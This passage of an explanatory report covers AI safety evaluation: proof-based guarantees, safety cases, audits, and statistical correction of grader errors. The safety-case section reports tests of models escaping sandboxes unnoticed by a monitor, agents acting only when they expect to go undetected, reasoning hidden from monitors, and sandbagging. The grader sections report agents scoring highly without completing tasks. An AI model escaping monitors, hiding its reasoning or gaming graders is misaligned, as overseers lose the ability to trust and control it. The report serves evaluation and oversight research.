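Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answered Dickson and other critics in 2025. She argued partly that the proposal promises a guarantee relative to a stated model, which others can criticise, and not certainty about the world. The model can be incomplete but deliberately cautious, so that anything it can't predict counts as possibly dangerous. For example, a cautious model of DNA synthesis might permit only sequences that experts already know to be harmless. This would block some valuable research, but it wouldn't require a simulation of the human body.

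The two sides differ mainly over how far the world model can be trusted. Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to ε if the world model is right, and δ is the chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. The overall chance of harm is at most ε + δ. If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a hundred, this limit is about one in a hundred, and a stronger proof would barely lower it. Reducing δ takes evidence about the world, and if that evidence consists of trials, the rule of three applies to it.

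AI has made proofs much easier to produce since 2024, which helps the proposal's supporters, but the problems Dickson raised, describing the world and defining harm, remain hard. Proof therefore looks most promising where both are simple, such as memory safety in a program or a spending limit in a payment system, and least promising for a general assistant that talks to millions of people.

### Safety cases and outside audits

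In practice, developers combine imperfect evidence from several sources. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries have used safety cases for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documentation. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard.

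OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two months later, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against misuse after release. A model has to pass a review before moving to the next stage.

Each grader result supports one step of such an argument. For example, the claim might be that an agent will rarely escape its sandbox unnoticed. Tests in which the agent never tried to escape might limit the rate of attempts to 0.1%. If other tests show that the sandbox and its monitor stop 90% of attempts, the rate of unnoticed escapes is at most about 0.01%. Combining two moderately strong pieces of evidence seems to produce much stronger evidence.

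The second number can be much worse than 90%. AISI asked models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 凤凰网科技 reports, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all test episodes, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Replacing 10% with 45% in the example would make the combined rate 0.045%.

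Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that an agent's attempts are as easy to stop in real use as in the tests. An agent that acts only when it expects to get away with it would break this assumption. Butler and Finelli raised a similar objection in 1993 to systems that rely on several separately written programs. They argued that calculations of extreme reliability for these systems depended on the programs failing independently, which no feasible experiment could establish.

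Monitors that read an agent's reasoning could add another check, but that check may be getting weaker. According to the same report, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening faster than they had expected.

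Outside audits matter because a developer chooses the tests, the grader and the definition of failure, and has an interest in the result. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for rigorous evaluations, precautions against models that deliberately underperform, and safety margins that allow for uncertainty (Apollo Research, 2026). OpenAI has backed two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

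An auditor can't judge a model's safety from a pass rate alone. To interpret 3,000 trials without a failure, the auditor also needs to know how many different prompts the trials used, which failures the grader could detect, whether the developer had trained the model on similar cases, and how often the model treated a trial as a possible test.

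## How can a grader's own errors be measured and corrected?

People can measure a grader's errors by giving it outputs whose correctness they already know. With enough trusted human verdicts, they can also correct the grader's estimate of a model's pass rate, but the correction doesn't show which of the grader's verdicts are wrong.

### Testing a grader before using it

A grader should pass a known correct solution and fail an empty one. These checks take minutes, and trying an empty solution would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench's airline tasks, where an agent that did nothing scored 38%. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any. They also recommend looking for odd patterns in early results. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on hard ones,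 there may be a shortcut.

A grader's errors can be measured by testing how often it rejects equivalent rewrites of correct answers, like those in Xin's audit, and how often it accepts deliberately wrong outputs. Asking a language-model grader for the same verdict twice also shows how consistent it is. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini reversed 8% of its verdicts at a common randomness setting.

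*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses a technique called fuzzing to search automatically for wrong outputs that a grader passes. Ray wrote graders for arithmetic answers, short programs and tool calls (a model's structured requests to other software, such as to schedule an event). Each grader had realistic bugs and a stricter counterpart. A program then generated outputs already labeled correct or incorrect, such as a solution that mentions the right number but ends with a different answer, and both graders scored them. A wrong output that passes only the buggy grader reveals a bug.

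Over ten runs, the buggy graders accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict graders accepted none. Ray planted the bugs and designed outputs to trigger them, so these rates don't show how often real graders err.

In the experiment, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false-positive rate for arithmetic from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the remaining false positives. A check for contradictory answers made no difference. The bugs were easy to exploit without seeing the grader's code. In 94 of 100 arithmetic trials, a search that could only submit outputs from a prepared pool and see their rewards needed at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that passed.

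Ray stresses that the finding of zero errors applies only to the generated cases. In each run, the strict arithmetic grader rejected all 120 wrong outputs. These outputs came from templates, so the result gives no bound on the false-positive rate for outputs that a model writes. If they had been a random sample of a model's wrong outputs, the rule of three would put that rate below 2.5%.

Accepting zero faulty outputs can also mean that the grader never worked. Ray ran 80 faulty tool calls through jsonschema, an existing tool. It accepted none of them because it could not parse any.

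To measure errors on real outputs, people have to read random samples of both passes and failures, because reading only the failures would miss the false positives. Suppose a grader accepts 6,000 of 10,000 outputs, and reviewers read 200 passes and 200 failures. They find that 14 of the passes are wrong and 15 of the failures are right. This suggests that about 420 of the 6,000 passes are wrong and about 300 of the 4,000 failures are right, so about 5,880 outputs are right overall. The false-positive rate is then 420 out of 4,120 wrong outputs, or about 10%, and the false-negative rate is 300 out of 5,880 right ones, or about 5%.

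### Correcting a pass rate

If a grader's error rates are already known, one formula corrects the pass rate. Let θ be the share of outputs that are right, p the share the grader accepts, f its false-positive rate and g its false-negative rate. The accepted outputs include right ones that the grader recognised and wrong ones that it missed, so p = θ(1 − g) + (1 − θ)f. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f)/(1 − f − g) = (p − f)/J.

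In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to correct medical screening results for the test's false positives and false negatives. The same correction applies to graders. If a grader accepts 60% of all outputs, and it accepts 10% of incorrect outputs and rejects 5% of correct ones, the true share of correct outputs is (0.60 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.05), or 58.8%.

The raw rate is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. This grader's two kinds of error cancel out only if the model is right two-thirds of the time. The errors also shrink the differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.5.

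People usually have to estimate the error rates from human labels, and dividing by J magnifies any mistake in those estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty. The table applies it to three invented graders that each accept 60% of a very large set of outputs. The error rates are estimated from 100 outputs that people labelled right and 100 that they labelled wrong.

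| False positives | False negatives | J | Corrected rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.85 | 58.8% | ± 4 points |
| 30% | 20% | 0.50 | 60.0% | ± 12 points |
| 55% | 35% | 0.10 | 50.0% | ± 68 points |

Labelling 200 random outputs and ignoring the grader would give a margin of about 7 points, so this correction is worthwhile only for the best of these graders. When J is 0, the formula divides by zero. Lee and colleagues tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

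The correction can give impossible results when there are too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated an error rate from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

A grader's error rates measured on one model may also be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the interval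 no longer excluded zero, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

These corrections adjust the overall rate, but they don't fix individual verdicts. In the catalogue study, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. These errors partly cancelled out, so the overall rate shifted by only four points, but 24 verdicts were wrong. Similarly, knowing that 58.8% of outputs are right doesn't show which 420 of the 6,000 that passed are wrong.

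### Combining many grades with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the grader's average over many outputs and adds the average difference between human and automatic verdicts on a small random sample. This correction does not require dividing by J.

Suppose a grader accepts 60% of 10,000 outputs. People label another 500, of which the grader accepts 310 and the people accept 304. The grader's pass rate on those 500 is too high by 6 in 500, or 1.2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 58.8%. The grader accepts a slightly higher share of the labelled sample (62%) than of the rest, but this matters little because the correction uses only the difference between the two sets of verdicts.

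A refinement gives the automatic grades less weight when they are less informative. If the grader is useless, the estimate uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when automatic grades are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between human and automatic scores. For the three graders in the table, this is about 73%, 25% and 1%.

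Prediction-powered inference requires people to label a sample of each model's outputs, which the simpler correction can sometimes avoid. It was the better method in Fiedler's biology test, where it correctly put Gemma ahead. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true value of 4.8.

An even simpler method may capture most of the benefit. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted outputs into ten groups by automatic score, took human labels from each group in proportion to its size, and averaged them. Adding the best fixed correction of the kind they tested reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5%. More elaborate schemes, which used early labels to decide where to collect more, sometimes helped, but their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

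### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Human labels are most expensive for the newest models, whose errors are hard to spot. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that automatic grades help least for these models. If a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it grades, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is at most 0.5. No unbiased method that labels a random sample can therefore save more than half of the human labels, however many automatic grades it uses.

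A high rate of agreement with people is weak evidence that a judge is useful. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 outputs. A judge that accepts all 100 is right 90% of the time, but it doesn't help separate right outputs from wrong ones, so it saves no human labels. A judge that wrongly accepts 5 outputs and wrongly rejects 5 is also right 90% of the time, but it saves about 20% of the labels. A judge that wrongly rejects 10 outputs and wrongly accepts none has the same accuracy and saves about 44%.

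Uncorrected grades can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and uses its own answers as the key. Models A and B get the same 80 right, plus 10 more for A and 15 more for B. The judge marks those extra right answers as wrong and the models' wrong answers as right, so A scores 90 and B scores 85, even though B answered more questions correctly.

In experiments with older models, Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge reduced the number of labels needed by less than half, except when leading models graded a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. The theoretical limit is also higher when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it could cut the labels needed to as little as a quarter, instead of half.

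### Where the trusted labels come from

All of these corrections treat human verdicts as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. But *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. If two reviewers make independent errors on yes-or-no questions and agree 80% of the time, each is wrong about 11% of the time, and a perfect grader measured against either of them would appear to be wrong just as often.

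More labels reduce sampling error, but they don't remove a bias the reviewers share. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tests a correction for judges' preference for long answers. The correction helped where human scores did not rise with length, but it made the results worse on a set of summaries where they did. The statistics can't show whether the reviewers valued useful detail or were simply impressed by length.

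The labels may also be less independent than they look. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of the 54 code-quality items, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. In the catalogue study, the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which may have drawn their answers towards it. Hiding the verdict from labellers is an easy improvement. Where possible, settling disputed labels with evidence that doesn't depend on opinion, such as running the code, is better still.

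When experts still disagree, it helps to count how many labels would have to change to overturn the conclusion. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), changing 7 of 600 labels was enough to erase one difference between two conditions, so that result is fragile if reviewers often disagree. Erasing another difference took 50 changes.

### What to report, and what it costs

A score is hard to interpret without information about the grader. The table combines the main items from Gupta and Joshi's reporting protocol and Fiedler's checklist.

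| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Grader | Name, version, settings and the share of outputs it could read |
| Errors | False positives and false negatives separately, with margins of error, for each model graded |
| Pass rate | Whether it is raw or corrected, and by which method |
| Human labels | How many there are, which models' outputs they cover and whether anyone audited them |
| Training | Error rates at the start and end, and a trusted score beside the reward |

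In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would list what reviewers removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, and the precautions against leaked answers. It would also give a second score on any cleaner subset. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing the findings of its benchmark audits without the label for each task, so outsiders cannot recalculate scores or challenge individual decisions. He wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check. Publishing every task would make leaks more likely, but a company could still publish its grader's error rates or let an outside auditor see the tasks.

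Much of this work is cheap. Ray's fuzzing ran on an ordinary computer, and Gupta and Joshi describe an automated process that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Human labels cost far more. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates that calibrating its judge of customer conversations would take about 200 human labels. At ten minutes per label, an expert would need about 33 hours, and a new model may require a new set of labels.
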